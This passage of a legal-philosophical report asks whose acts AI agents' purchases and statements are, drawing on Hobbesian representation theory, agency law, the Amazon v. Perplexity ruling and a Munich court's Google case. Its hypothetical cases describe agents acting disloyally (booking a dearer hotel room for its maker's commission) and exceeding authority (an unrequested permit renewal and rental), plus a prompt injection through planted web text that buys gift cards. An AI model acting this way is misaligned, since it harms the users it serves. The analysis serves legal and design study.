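Fleming would first divide the cost of a war among the subjects who authorized the government that waged it. If that left a shortfall, he would turn to those who were incapable of authorizing the government, then to later generations, and finally to consistent dissenters. Later generations count as authors "by fiction", much as a child does when parents appoint a lawyer for them. In *Dr Sean Fleming*, an interview in the Cambridge Journal of Political Affairs, he explains that later generations can break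 the fiction by objecting, so a "perpetual" treaty is only ever provisional.

The three relations suit a company's chatbot quite well because each involves a different party. The directors authorize the chatbot, it promises a refund in the company's name, and the shareholders bear most of the cost. With the hotel agent, all three relations involve the user, since she gives the authority, the agent acts in her name, and she pays the bill.

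### Lechner, Crignon and the red house

Lechner, in *Lechner on Leviathan on a Leash*, objects that Fleming treats representation as the main concept and authorization as secondary. Lechner reads Hobbes the other way round. Authorization does more than appoint somebody, because it transfers rights by covenant and so creates a state with rights that nobody had before. A theory that mostly describes who speaks for whom cannot explain how a state's rights differ from those of a family or a crowd.

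Fleming replies that authorization plays the normative role in his theory too, since it separates those who "personate" from those who "impersonate". He concedes that his version of it owes as much to Rousseau and the philosopher Bernard Williams as to Hobbes, and in the Cambridge Journal of Political Affairs he admits to cherry-picking. His reply answers the charge that he neglects authorization, but it less clearly answers Lechner's deeper point, because he gives up the covenant that, on her account, turned a crowd into something with rights. For AI agents, the useful part of his reply is the distinction between personating and impersonating. The permit agent impersonates the user, even if it helps her, because it acts in her name without a right to.

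*Crignon on Leviathan on a Leash* raises two objections to Fleming's theory. Crignon argues that states are responsible to one another because a system of international law treats them as persons, an idea of Leibniz's that has little to do with who authorized whom. Fleming accepts that his theory needs binding international law but insists that a state gets its personality from its own subjects and representatives. Crignon also asks why a state that owns its acts should not be guilty of them too. In 1995 President Chirac declared that France, and not only the officials of the time, was guilty of the Vel' d'Hiv roundup, the mass arrest of Jews in Paris in 1942.

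Fleming answers that actions can pass from a representative to the person represented, but intentions cannot. He imagines asking an estate agent to buy him a house of any colour. She buys a red one because she likes red houses. He can then truly say that he bought a red house, but not that he intended to buy a red one. Since guilt requires an intention, a wrongful act can belong to a state even though only its officials are guilty of it. This doesn't fully explain Chirac's speech, which many people took to be more than a figurative way of talking about officials. The example does fit the hotel agent, though, because the user booked the £148 room without intending to enrich the agent's maker.

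It fits less well with what Fleming says about corruption. In the book, a ruler who borrows in the state's name to enrich himself may be misrepresenting the state, and the state may refuse to repay the loan. The hotel agent's motive was corrupt too. The difference is presumably that the user got the room she had asked for. The agent would be more like the corrupt ruler if it had booked a second room that nobody needed, simply to meet its target.

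### Robotic representatives

Fleming ends *Leviathan on a Leash* with a discussion of machines. In one example, a soldier sends an autonomous vehicle to deliver supplies, and it swerves onto a pavement and runs over a pedestrian. The soldier only set the destination. The manufacturer may also have been careful, because the vehicle learned part of its behaviour on the road. Fleming sees an "attribution gap" here, because something currently counts as an act of state only if it is first the act of some individual, and there may be no such individual.

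Fleming considers two familiar ways to think about the vehicle. One treats it as a tool, an extension of whoever uses it, which works for a hammer but not for a machine whose behaviour nobody could foresee. The other comes from a 2017 European Parliament resolution, which suggested making advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, with an insurance fund to pay for it. Fleming prefers a position between the two, in which a robot could be a representative that acts for others and never for itself: "It can perform actions, but it cannot take responsibility for them." Its acts would then belong directly to the state or company it represents, without first being attributed to a human operator.

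Companies already work somewhat like this. In 1979 an Air New Zealand flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people aboard. An inquiry traced the crash mainly to poor organization within the company, which had led to a faulty flight plan. No single employee could have foreseen the crash, but the airline could still be held responsible. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Fleming calls an autonomous system "collective action congealed in an object", and suspects that the responsibility problems it raises are less new than they look.

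In Fleming's last case, a fleet of military drones attacks a convoy of refugees after misidentifying it as enemy forces, although everyone involved had taken reasonable precautions. He would hold those who deployed the drones liable as authors of the attack, but nobody would be guilty, because nobody intended it. To give public anger an outlet, he suggests reviving *deodand*, an old English rule under which the owner of an animal or object that had killed someone forfeited it to the Crown.

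The weak step in Fleming's argument is his claim that "to deploy the drones is to authorize them". He supports it by comparing deployers with employers, but an employer is liable for a driver's careless accident without having authorized the carelessness. The comparison therefore shows at most that deployers should be liable for an attack, which might still not be their act. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. Fleming rejects unlimited authority for governments, but if switching on a machine authorizes everything it then does, the machine has the same authority "without stint" that Hobbes gave the sovereign.

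A page earlier he gives a better formulation, asking in each case whether the robot had authority to act in the state's name, which allows for the answer to be no. The two formulations give different results for the permit agent. If deploying an agent authorizes its acts, the user became the author of the £60 renewal when she turned on an email sorter. If the agent needed authority for that particular kind of act, she is not its author, because sorting email doesn't include buying permits.

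The drone case is also hard to apply to her because an army that owns its drones and sends them out is both the deployer and the user. With the permit agent, one company offers the service and the user switches it on, and Fleming's argument gives no reason to pick one over the other as the author.

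## Whether software can be a representative at all

Fleming allows a robot to represent a state, but American law, at least on paper, does not allow a program to represent anyone. The usual starting point is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which sums up the rules American judges have developed on acting for others. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Its restatements do not bind courts, but courts often follow them.

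### What the Restatement requires

The Restatement defines agency as a "fiduciary relationship" between two persons, a principal and an agent. The principal must show that she agrees to have the agent act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent must agree to do so. "Fiduciary" means that the agent must put the principal's interests before his own when acting for her.

Suppose a woman asks her brother to sell her car. Her request shows her assent, and he can consent by saying yes or by advertising the car. He acts on her behalf because the money from the sale is hers. She keeps control because she can tell him to refuse anything below £2,000 or to call off the sale. If any of these elements is missing, there is no agency. A dealer who buys the car to resell it acts for himself, a friend who sells it without asking lacks her assent, and she cannot make a stranger her agent just by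 announcing it.

The user who told her AI agent to order 40 office chairs did much the same as the sister. Her instruction showed her assent, the chairs are for her, and she can stop the agent before it pays. The agent must still consent, and both sides must be persons. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the Restatement defines a person as a human being, a government body, or an organization or other entity that can have legal rights and obligations. An official comment excludes computer programs, along with animals and inanimate objects. According to the comment, a program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs are "at present" only "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

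Kolt points out that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule later, and that the comment relies on a single article, by Joseph Sommer in 2000, and ignores earlier writers who disagreed. One of them, John Fischer, had argued in 1997 that a computer should get the same legal treatment as a human agent when a principal uses it in the same way. Powell thinks the comment is out of date because Sommer had in mind machines that merely follow their programming. Powell would now recognize autonomous systems as persons. But greater autonomy is probably not enough, because the test is whether the law gives something rights and duties. The Restatement's notes quote the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that a cat stalking a bird really has a purpose, and cats are still not persons in agency law.

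### Consent, duties and answerability

Sommer's reasons were that a programmed machine owes no duties, has no will of its own, cannot be sued and has no interests. Together with the Restatement's definition, they suggest an argument that does not depend on American law:

1. A representative must consent to the role.
2. It must be able to owe duties to the person it represents.
3. It must be answerable when it oversteps its authority.
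4. Software can do none of these things.
5. Therefore software cannot be a representative.

Roman law is the standard counterexample to the claim that a representative must be able to consent. Hobbes's account drew on Roman rules about ship's captains and shop managers, and many of those managers were slaves. A slave was not a legal person and could not refuse the job, yet the contracts he made for his master's business could bind the master. Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, use this example against the objection that software lacks the legal power to consent. They add that Anglo-American law requires no contract between principal and agent, only that the principal be willing to let the agent bind her.

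Roman slavery is not a model to follow, and a consent rule should prevent anyone from holding a master's power over an unwilling person. An agent takes on burdens for someone else's benefit, so he needs to be able to refuse. This reason for requiring consent is weaker for software, because if Sommer is right that a program has no interests, a right to refuse would not protect anything.

The duties of a human agent, which *AI agent agency* lists as loyalty, obedience, care and candour, matter mainly to the principal. Suppose a mother sends her ten-year-old to the corner shop to buy milk on the family's account. The mother owes the shop for the milk, whatever legal duties of loyalty a ten-year-old can have. Chopra and White note that children who cannot make contracts for themselves can make them for adults. The lack of a duty of loyalty might still matter to the mother if the child kept the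 change. A human agent who takes a secret commission on a hotel booking generally has to hand it over to the client, but the user of the AI hotel agent would need a claim against the company behind it.

Many human agents cannot usefully be held to account either. An employee who orders £50,000 of flooring on his own initiative may have only £300 in the bank, or may have moved abroad by the time the bill arrives. Lawyers do not conclude from this that he was never the company's agent. Chopra and White also give little weight to the third party's right to sue an agent who wrongly claimed authority, because people don't rely on it much. The employee can still lose his job or go to prison, though, and Riedl and Desai point out that the law uses such penalties to discipline human agents. It cannot discipline software in this way.

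However, somebody else can supply the safeguard that software lacks here. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a Roman example. A master could give his slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and was then liable for that business up to the value of the fund.

The Roman comparison is imperfect because a slave knew what a sale was. Roman law denied him personhood despite his abilities, whereas the doubts about software are partly about its abilities. Chopra and White concede that a human agent must be of sound mind, which means understanding the nature of the act, and that this rule would need adapting for software. They answer that courts can only go by conduct. A shopping website that sends the buyer the right details and updates the seller's records does what a telephone clerk would do. For contracts this seems good enough,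 since contract law already goes mostly by outward behaviour. The argument is also easier to accept for a current AI agent, which can explain the terms of a furniture rental better than many people who sign one.

The argument therefore counts against calling software an agent in the Restatement's full sense, which includes duties between agent and principal. It leaves open whether a program's acts can bind the person it acts for. On Martell's reading of Hobbes, they can if the user simply declares it, and a Roman master in effect made such a declaration when he put a slave in charge of his shop.

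### Tool, agent, duty-bearer or person

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers, selected from more than 3,000 search results, and found two main ways of describing AI agents, as systems or tools that pursue goals by themselves and as agents of a particular principal. Lawyers have more options, and at least four are worth comparing.

The simplest view is that an AI agent is a tool, so everything it does counts as its user's act, even if the user did not intend or predict it or it was a mistake. Chopra and White note that this is stricter than the rule for human agents. They found this approach in most proposals for laws on electronic contracts, and at least one court has called an AI assistant a tool. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a newer, related approach. A public register would list each AI agent as a legal object and link it to an identified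 person or company, and software would check its legal limits each time the agent acted.

Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, thinks that treating software as a tool makes some contracts doubtful, whereas Chopra and White think it makes them binding. A contract traditionally needs somebody's assent, and when a trading algorithm picks terms for reasons that neither its owner nor its programmer could have predicted, it is hard to say who assented. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model statute, may make such contracts valid merely because they are electronic, which Scholz fears would invite fraud. The disagreement seems to be about what "tool" means. It could mean that the user wanted whatever the software did, which is often false, or that she has to answer for it whether or not she wanted it. For example, an order still counts as the buyer's if she types an extra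 zero and asks for ten times as many chairs as she wanted.

Scholz would instead treat some algorithms as "constructive agents" for the purpose of making contracts. A mere tool, such as a simple spreadsheet, makes no independent decisions that change its owner's legal relationships. An algorithm is more like a servant when someone gives it a goal and limits, and it handles details that person does not know about. In that case, the company using the algorithm has authorized the resulting contract or approves it afterwards.

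This test helps to explain why nobody thinks of a vending machine as its owner's representative, since the machine has nothing left to decide. An AI agent buying chairs still has to choose between new and second-hand ones. The line is not sharp, since eBay's bidding software, which Chopra and White mention, decides what a buyer offers, but by a fixed rule and only up to a maximum she has set. Scholz also cites little case law. The precedent is a 1992 decision that an algorithm for rating the safety of trucking companies was more than a tool, in a dispute about whether the government had to disclose it. In Oxford Law Blogs (2018), Scholz puts the argument in terms of contracts between businesses, so it would fit an office's order for 40 chairs better than a private traveller's booking of a room in Lisbon.

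Chopra and White consider a broader version, in which the AI agent is a legal agent without being a person, much like the Roman slave. Its authority covers the contracts it is both permitted and able to make. They distinguish autonomy from erratic behaviour, since a good employee makes many decisions without her employer's knowledge and still stays within her limits. An essay in Communications of the ACM defends the same status as a way to protect people who use or deal with programs, rather than to give the programs rights.

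Kolt lists both supporters and critics of this position. Anthony Bellia thinks the result would be "unrecognizable" as a relationship of principal and agent. Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops being useful just when AI becomes most troublesome, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority. This conflicts with Kolt's suggested compromise, under which the case for agency law gets stronger as AI agents become more autonomous. But Chesterman's objection is about who should be liable, and a legislature could make the user or the developer liable for an unauthorized act without pretending that the user had authorized it.

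O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, are more worried about crime and the abuse of government power than about contracts. They fear "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law to serve their principals. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents and to require designs that refuse illegal orders. These duties would supplement the liability of the people behind the agents, and would matter most where that liability is weak, as in government, where officials often have immunity. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes the resulting status as obligations without corresponding rights. It also objects that a trained model is not ordinary code, so nobody can guarantee its behaviour by writing a rule into it. O'Keefe and colleagues do not propose to hard-code laws, since current models can already read and reason about them. However, they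 expect that AI agents will not follow the law by default, so making a model reliable is still difficult.

A law-following agent would refuse to do anything the user has no right to do herself, which Hobbes thought nobody could authorize. In case D, it would not tell the seller that the user runs a charity. If it told that lie anyway, it would breach its own duty, but that would not settle whether the lie was also the user's. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that AI agents' conduct will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever lawyers call the agents. That is true, and a good reason to train them well, but it does not settle whose conduct it is.

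Leibo and colleagues go furthest, treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers when it finds this useful, rather than as a fact about minds to be discovered. A community can also confer some of these rights and responsibilities without the others, much as a tenant can farm a field that only the landlord can sell. An AI agent could then make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote or being conscious. In maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship itself, and a court can order its sale if the owner does not appear. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person without claiming that it was conscious.

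An AI agent with a suitable bundle of rights and responsibilities would be a "natural person" in Hobbes's sense, because its acts could count as its own. Leibo and colleagues mainly want this for agents without a known owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. For an agent with a known user, personhood adds less than it seems to. Suing a ship, as maritime law allows, is largely a way of getting at its owner's money. The "digital peculium" that Leibo and colleagues suggest, which is money or insurance registered for the agent, would have a similar effect. If it also capped the owner's liability, as the Roman peculium did, victims would bear any loss above the cap.

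Leibo and colleagues reply that an owner might escape liability by arguing that he could not have foreseen what his agent did. A statute could remove that defence without making software a person. Leibo and colleagues also admit that an agent under sanctions might copy itself and return with new credentials. Chopra and White, who consider personhood unnecessary for contracts, raise the related problem of whether many communicating copies of one program count as one agent or as a group.

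### Agency law as a source of design principles

Engineers can learn from agency law even if it does not apply to their products. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* explicitly uses it as "an analytic lens" and does not examine its legal application. In one example, a user asks an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A human agent given that instruction would have to work out which ways of making money were acceptable, when to report back and whether to delegate some of the work. Agency law has principles for each of these. Economists add the problem that an agent usually knows things its principal does not. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work on software, because a bonus may not change how it pursues a goal, a person can hardly monitor something that works far faster than she does, and it is unclear how anyone would fine it.

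Riedl and Desai compare agency law with how companies train their models. They find that the common aims of making a model helpful, honest and harmless leave out loyalty and disclosure. The hotel agent lacked loyalty, and a model could favour its maker's business partners in the same way without saying anything false. Disclosure matters because a third party needs to know whom an agent is acting for to decide whether to deal with that person.

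In a later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet". They oppose applying it directly because AI agents are "fundamentally software", and worry that doing so would help people who want to argue that software is conscious. Engineers also have means of control that employers lack. For example, an online shop can require outside programs to use an interface that accepts only certain requests. Desai and Riedl consider this arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on a human agent.

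These are sensible suggestions, and a loyal agent would have booked the £110 hotel room. But a hotel cannot tell from how well an agent was trained whether it has a binding reservation. A furniture company's interface does not contain what the user authorized, so it would accept a 12-month rental from the user's agent as readily as from anyone else's.

### Whether a tool can go too far

All four positions are consistent with the user owing the £3,900 in case A, but they differ on the rental in case C. If the AI agent is a tool, the rental binds her, though Chopra and White think she could often recover her loss from the designer. If the AI is a legal agent, she can disown the rental unless the agent had authority to sign it or she gave the rental company reason to believe it did. The company could not sue the agent but might have a claim against the designer. If the AI is a person, the company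 can also sue it, but can recover only what it owns. A duty to follow the law does not help with this case, because renting furniture is legal.

Under the tool view, the rental cannot exceed the agent's authority, because a tool has no authority. The user's limits of 40 chairs, £4,000 and a Friday deadline would then describe how she hoped her software would behave, without limiting what she could owe. She might still escape the rental under the rules on mistakes in contracts, but those tend to depend on what the other side knew, not on what she had permitted. This is hard to accept, because people instruct such software in ordinary sentences because they expect it to observe the limits in them. Treating the AI agent as a legal agent for the purpose of making contracts fits that practice better, and it does not require anyone to believe that the software has consented to anything.

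The tool view also requires deciding who is using the tool. In case E, someone planted text on a web page to make the agent buy gift cards, and arguably used the agent more effectively than its owner did. Even without an intruder, the Restatement's phrase "the persons who use them" could refer to the woman who typed the instruction or to the company that runs the software for her.

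## User, deployer or developer: whose agent is it

The user and the company that runs the software for her can each claim to be using the AI agent. The developer also has some claim, because it trained the model that picks each step. At least five tests could decide between them: who gave the instruction, who can control or stop the agent, who benefits from the act, in whose name the agent acts, and whose machines carry out the act.

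### Five tests on one order of chairs

In case A the agent bought 40 chairs for £3,900, as the user asked. Suppose also that the service runs the agent's browser on its own servers, the model runs in the developer's data centre, and the seller pays the service a small commission.

| Test | Result in case A |
|---|---|
| Who gave the instruction? | The user, within standing instructions that the deployer wrote |
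| Who can control or stop the agent? | The user can cancel this order, the deployer can switch off the service, and the developer can withdraw the model |
| Who benefits? | The user gets chairs, the deployer a commission, and the developer a fee for the use of its model |
| In whose name does it act? | The user's |
| Whose machines do the acting? | The deployer's and the developer's |

The user clearly owes the £3,900, so a test that attributes the purchase here to one of the companies cannot by itself settle who made a purchase. The machines test is the weakest, because an accountant who files a tax return from her own laptop still files it for her client. The benefit test is only slightly better, since the user would owe the same money if she had ordered the chairs as a gift for a school.

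Control is harder to dismiss because the Restatement makes it part of the definition of agency. But control there is the principal's right to tell the agent how to do the errand, which is much more than a power to switch something off. The user's bank can block the card payment up to the last moment, but that does not make the bank the buyer of the chairs.

The instruction and the name both point to the user, but they can also mislead. In case E, the instruction to buy gift cards came from whoever planted the text on the seller's page. The permit agent used its user's name without her permission. To exclude these cases, the instruction has to come from someone with a right to give it, and the agent needs permission to use the name. Both conditions depend on authority. The tests are probably most useful for finding the person whose authority matters, but somebody still has to check whether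 that person gave it.

### Comet goes shopping on Amazon

In the American lawsuit *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the two sides rely on different tests. Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Judge Smith (2026) explains that when the user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the user's browser carries them out. Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's servers themselves.

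Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products into its store, and it repeated this afterwards. A browser normally identifies itself to each website with a short text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and obtained information from it, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

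On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to stop the Assistant from using customers' accounts until the case was decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering those accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, though she had indicated at the hearing that the decision was close. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the injunction never took effect because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed.

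Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, Power Ventures had promotional messages sent to their Facebook friends, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court held that the company needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*, a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, criticized Chesney for ignoring what was new about Comet, which acts as the user's delegate rather than merely collecting data.

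The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple is making the purchase. It argued that any intention behind the Assistant's clicks was the user's. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper", and that Perplexity's servers directed it. In effect, Perplexity relied on the instruction and the machines, while Amazon relied on control. According to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung said at the June hearing that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", and suggested another one, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then goes in.

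On August 4, 2026, the court ruled for Perplexity and lifted the injunction. Smith began with the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. Smith reasoned that "whoever" means a person and the Assistant is a tool, so the Assistant could not be the one who accessed Amazon. That left either the user or Perplexity as the one using the tool, and Smith chose the user. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entering Amazon's computers.

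Smith set *Power Ventures* aside because the court in that case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and had focused on whether it had permission. The precedent Perplexity preferred was not a perfect match for him either, because it was a 2022 decision about a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, whereas the Assistant moves around the site. He also relied on the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was hacking Amazon, ordinary customers who asked the Assistant to buy something might be helping Perplexity commit a crime, and Smith doubted that Congress had wanted that.

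The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. He decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove "access" under the two statutes on the evidence so far. He left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, and whether different facts might show that it controlled the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. (Whether it should have to admit their agents is a separate matter.)

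On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The refusal left the August ruling in place and the lawsuit undecided.

### If the browser ran on Perplexity's servers

Much of the ruling depends on where the browser runs. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises AI companies that "architecture matters" and that the result may differ for an agent that contacts a website's servers directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) likewise describes more risk for agents that do not use the customer's computer as a relay.

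Two users might type the same sentence and receive the same chairs, one using Comet and the other a service whose browser runs in a data centre. On this reading, the first has accessed the shop's computers herself, while the second may have had a company do it. Neither could tell the difference from her screen. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu points out that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already works on its own virtual computer, and expects more products to do the same.

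Judging by architecture alone can also attribute an act to the user when it is someone else's. Suppose a swindler persuades a pensioner to install a remote-control program, then uses it from another country to empty her bank account. The bank receives requests only from her computer, but it would be very odd to conclude that the swindler never accessed the bank's system. Perplexity's case differs because Comet's user asked for the shopping, while the pensioner did not ask anyone to take her money. The user's instruction must therefore be part of the reason for the Ninth Circuit's result, even though more of the opinion is about servers.

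In comments below McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Goldman, who teaches internet law, compares the ruling with two older disputes. In one of them, *Cablevision*, a company offered video recording as an online service. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. If the location of the machines had decided the question, the copies would have counted as the company's.

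In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying up scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the murky facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses to make them harder to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman asks whether the reasoning in *Perplexity* would have required Ticketmaster to sue only the brokers, or whether *RMG* suggests that Amazon should win on other grounds. He thinks one could reconcile the cases by treating a software provider as the relevant actor once it helps its users enough, but he calls this line "undefined and currently invisible".

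The cases may conflict less than Goldman fears. A company can be liable for helping with someone else's act, so RMG's defeat does not imply that RMG bought the tickets. *Cablevision* is the more useful comparison for AI agents, though an imperfect one. A user who asks for 40 chairs leaves the choice of chair to the agent, so her instruction explains less of what happens next than a customer's decision to record a particular programme does.

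Wu proposes asking whose purposes the agent is serving. A provider whose agent does what the user asked would presumptively inherit the user's right to enter the site, wherever the servers are. The provider would lose that protection for any access that served its own ends. Wu thinks the software itself cannot hold authority because it is not a person, so the authority belongs to "the provider behind it". This makes the company the user's agent in the legal sense and the software the company's tool. The approach neatly avoids the problem that a program cannot owe duties. It resembles hiring a firm of personal shoppers whose director, like the provider, doesn't know about each order. It would still need some sign that the company had agreed to act for the user and not merely to rent her software.

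The errand test works fairly well for the hotel agent, which chose the more expensive room to earn its developer a commission. The agent used the hotel's website only to book a room, as the user had asked, so entering the site was part of her errand, even if the choice of room was disloyal. If the agent had also copied the hotel's whole price list for its developer's database, that extra access would have been the developer's. Wu concedes that a website's operator never sees the user's instruction, but answers that the operator can examine the requests the site receives and get the rest of the evidence in a lawsuit. This is a slow way to learn whether the access was the user's or the developer's.

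These answers are also limited, because accessing a website and buying something on it are different acts. If a woman orders a coat by telephone and sends a courier to collect it, the courier enters the shop, but she is the buyer. Similarly, a court could decide that a company running an agent in its data centre had accessed a website, and the user would still owe the £3,900 for her chairs.

### Google's summaries in Munich

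A few months earlier, a German court had attributed an AI's words to the company rather than the user. Google's search engine often places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The Overview said there were signs of scams, such as subscription traps and frequent changes of name. It also linked the publisher to companies that had nothing to do with it, and ended with advice for customers.

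The publisher and a related company asked for an interim order. Google argued that it was a search engine that automatically displays other people's information, so it was at most an indirect contributor and had duties only once somebody had pointed out an obvious violation. On May 28, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) rejected that argument, held Google directly responsible and prohibited most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

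The court treated the Overview as Google's own statement for several reasons. The Overview went beyond displaying the search results, because it contained an evaluation of them in its own words and under its own headings. It also contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, so if those claims were not Google's, the publisher would have had nobody to sue over them. Google replied that users know they have to check AI answers against the links. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it, and that a summary everyone had to check would not be much use.

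The court also attributed the results to Google because Google controls the AI. Google introduced it and offers it to users, and only Google can influence the service and its algorithms. This reasoning is sensible in a case about false statements, but as a general rule it would attribute far too many acts to the companies that provide AI. A user cannot influence the algorithms of her shopping agent either, so the purchase of the chairs in case A would be the company's act, and she would owe the seller nothing.

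On June 1 another German court, the Regional Court of Berlin II, took a different view and rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the court refused to treat the summaries as the search company's own commercial communication, because users understand them as drawn from other people's websites. The disagreement is real but not quite direct, because a trademark claim depends on whether a company used a sign in its own business communication, while the Munich case was about who had made a damaging claim.

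The person searching in the Munich case typed the query, just as Comet's users typed their shopping requests, but nobody suggested that the claims about scams were hers. The best way to distinguish the two cases is by whose name the agent acted in. Amazon received orders from a customer's account, while the Overview appeared on Google's page as Google's answer. Neither court used those words, but the Munich court came close when it started by asking whether a reasonable user would see Google as taking responsibility for the content.

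The name identifies the right party in both cases because it was genuine. Google published the Overview, and the customers had asked for the shopping. With a thief or the permit agent, the same test would wrongly attribute the transaction to the person named on it. The name is a good way to find out who is supposed to be acting, but whether that person really is acting depends on authority.

### Two rules that leave authority out

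Lawmakers have sometimes made attribution easier by leaving out the question of authority. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, now law in nearly every American state, lets the parties' "electronic agents" form a contract with one another even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. The statute defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or answers transactions without a person reviewing each one, and the definition does not imply that the program represents anyone.

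If the chair seller also uses software, section 14 prevents either side from escaping the sale in case A merely because no person approved it. The same objection also fails for the 12-month rental in case C. But section 14 refers to the electronic agents *of the parties* and provides no test for whose agent a program is. A separate section attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, but other evidence must prove that it was.

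Under the official comment on section 14, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. In 1999, the same business would often have done both. With an AI agent, the developer does most of what corresponds to programming, while the user puts the agent to use, so the comment could support attributing the intention to either of them.

UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on their own procedure for attribution. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution, but a separate article can stop the other party from relying on an action it should have known was unexpected.

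The words "for that purpose" help identify the user in case A. The service company also uses the agent, but to earn fees and commissions, so the user is the person who uses it to buy chairs. In case C, the rule probably makes the rental hers as well, whether or not her instruction about 40 chairs permitted it. A seller would welcome this because he would not have to investigate an instruction he cannot see. For her, the rule is close to treating the agent as a tool and has all the same disadvantages.

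Case E is difficult because one could say that whoever planted the text was using the agent to buy the gift cards. But if we describe the purpose more broadly as online shopping, the purchase counts as the user's. A rule that drops the question of authority must still decide how broadly to describe what the user was doing, and that decision raises most of the same disagreements about what she authorized.

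### Whose instructions count inside the model

AI developers have to decide whose instructions their agents will follow. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and users. Anthropic generally gets the most trust and users the least, though the ranking is not strict. Claude should treat an operator much like a fairly trusted employer and follow reasonable instructions without demanding a reason for each. It should trust a user about as much as it would an adult member of the public. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not direct it to work against users' basic interests.

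OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, arranges instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from "developers", OpenAI's term for the companies that build applications on its models, which this report calls deployers. Users' instructions come third, and default guidelines that developers or users can change come last. Both companies tell their models to treat text found on a web page or returned by a tool as information, not as an order, and a model that always did so would never buy the gift cards in case E.

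These rankings are easy to misread, especially because of the word "principal". In agency law, an agent's act counts as the principal's, while Anthropic uses "principal" for anyone whose instructions Claude should take into account. A stockbroker has to put the exchange's rules above his client's wishes, but that doesn't make the exchange the buyer when he buys shares for her. Similarly, if an agent orders 40 chairs for a user, the deployer doesn't become the buyer just because its instructions outrank the user's.

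The rankings could matter more for the question the Ninth Circuit left open. A company that can overrule the user on any point has a kind of control over the agent, and a website's lawyers might cite a published chain of command as evidence of that control. By itself, that evidence seems weak, since nearly every such product has similar rules and most of them only prohibit certain actions. Evidence that the company had steered a particular purchase would be much stronger.

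### When the company overrides the user

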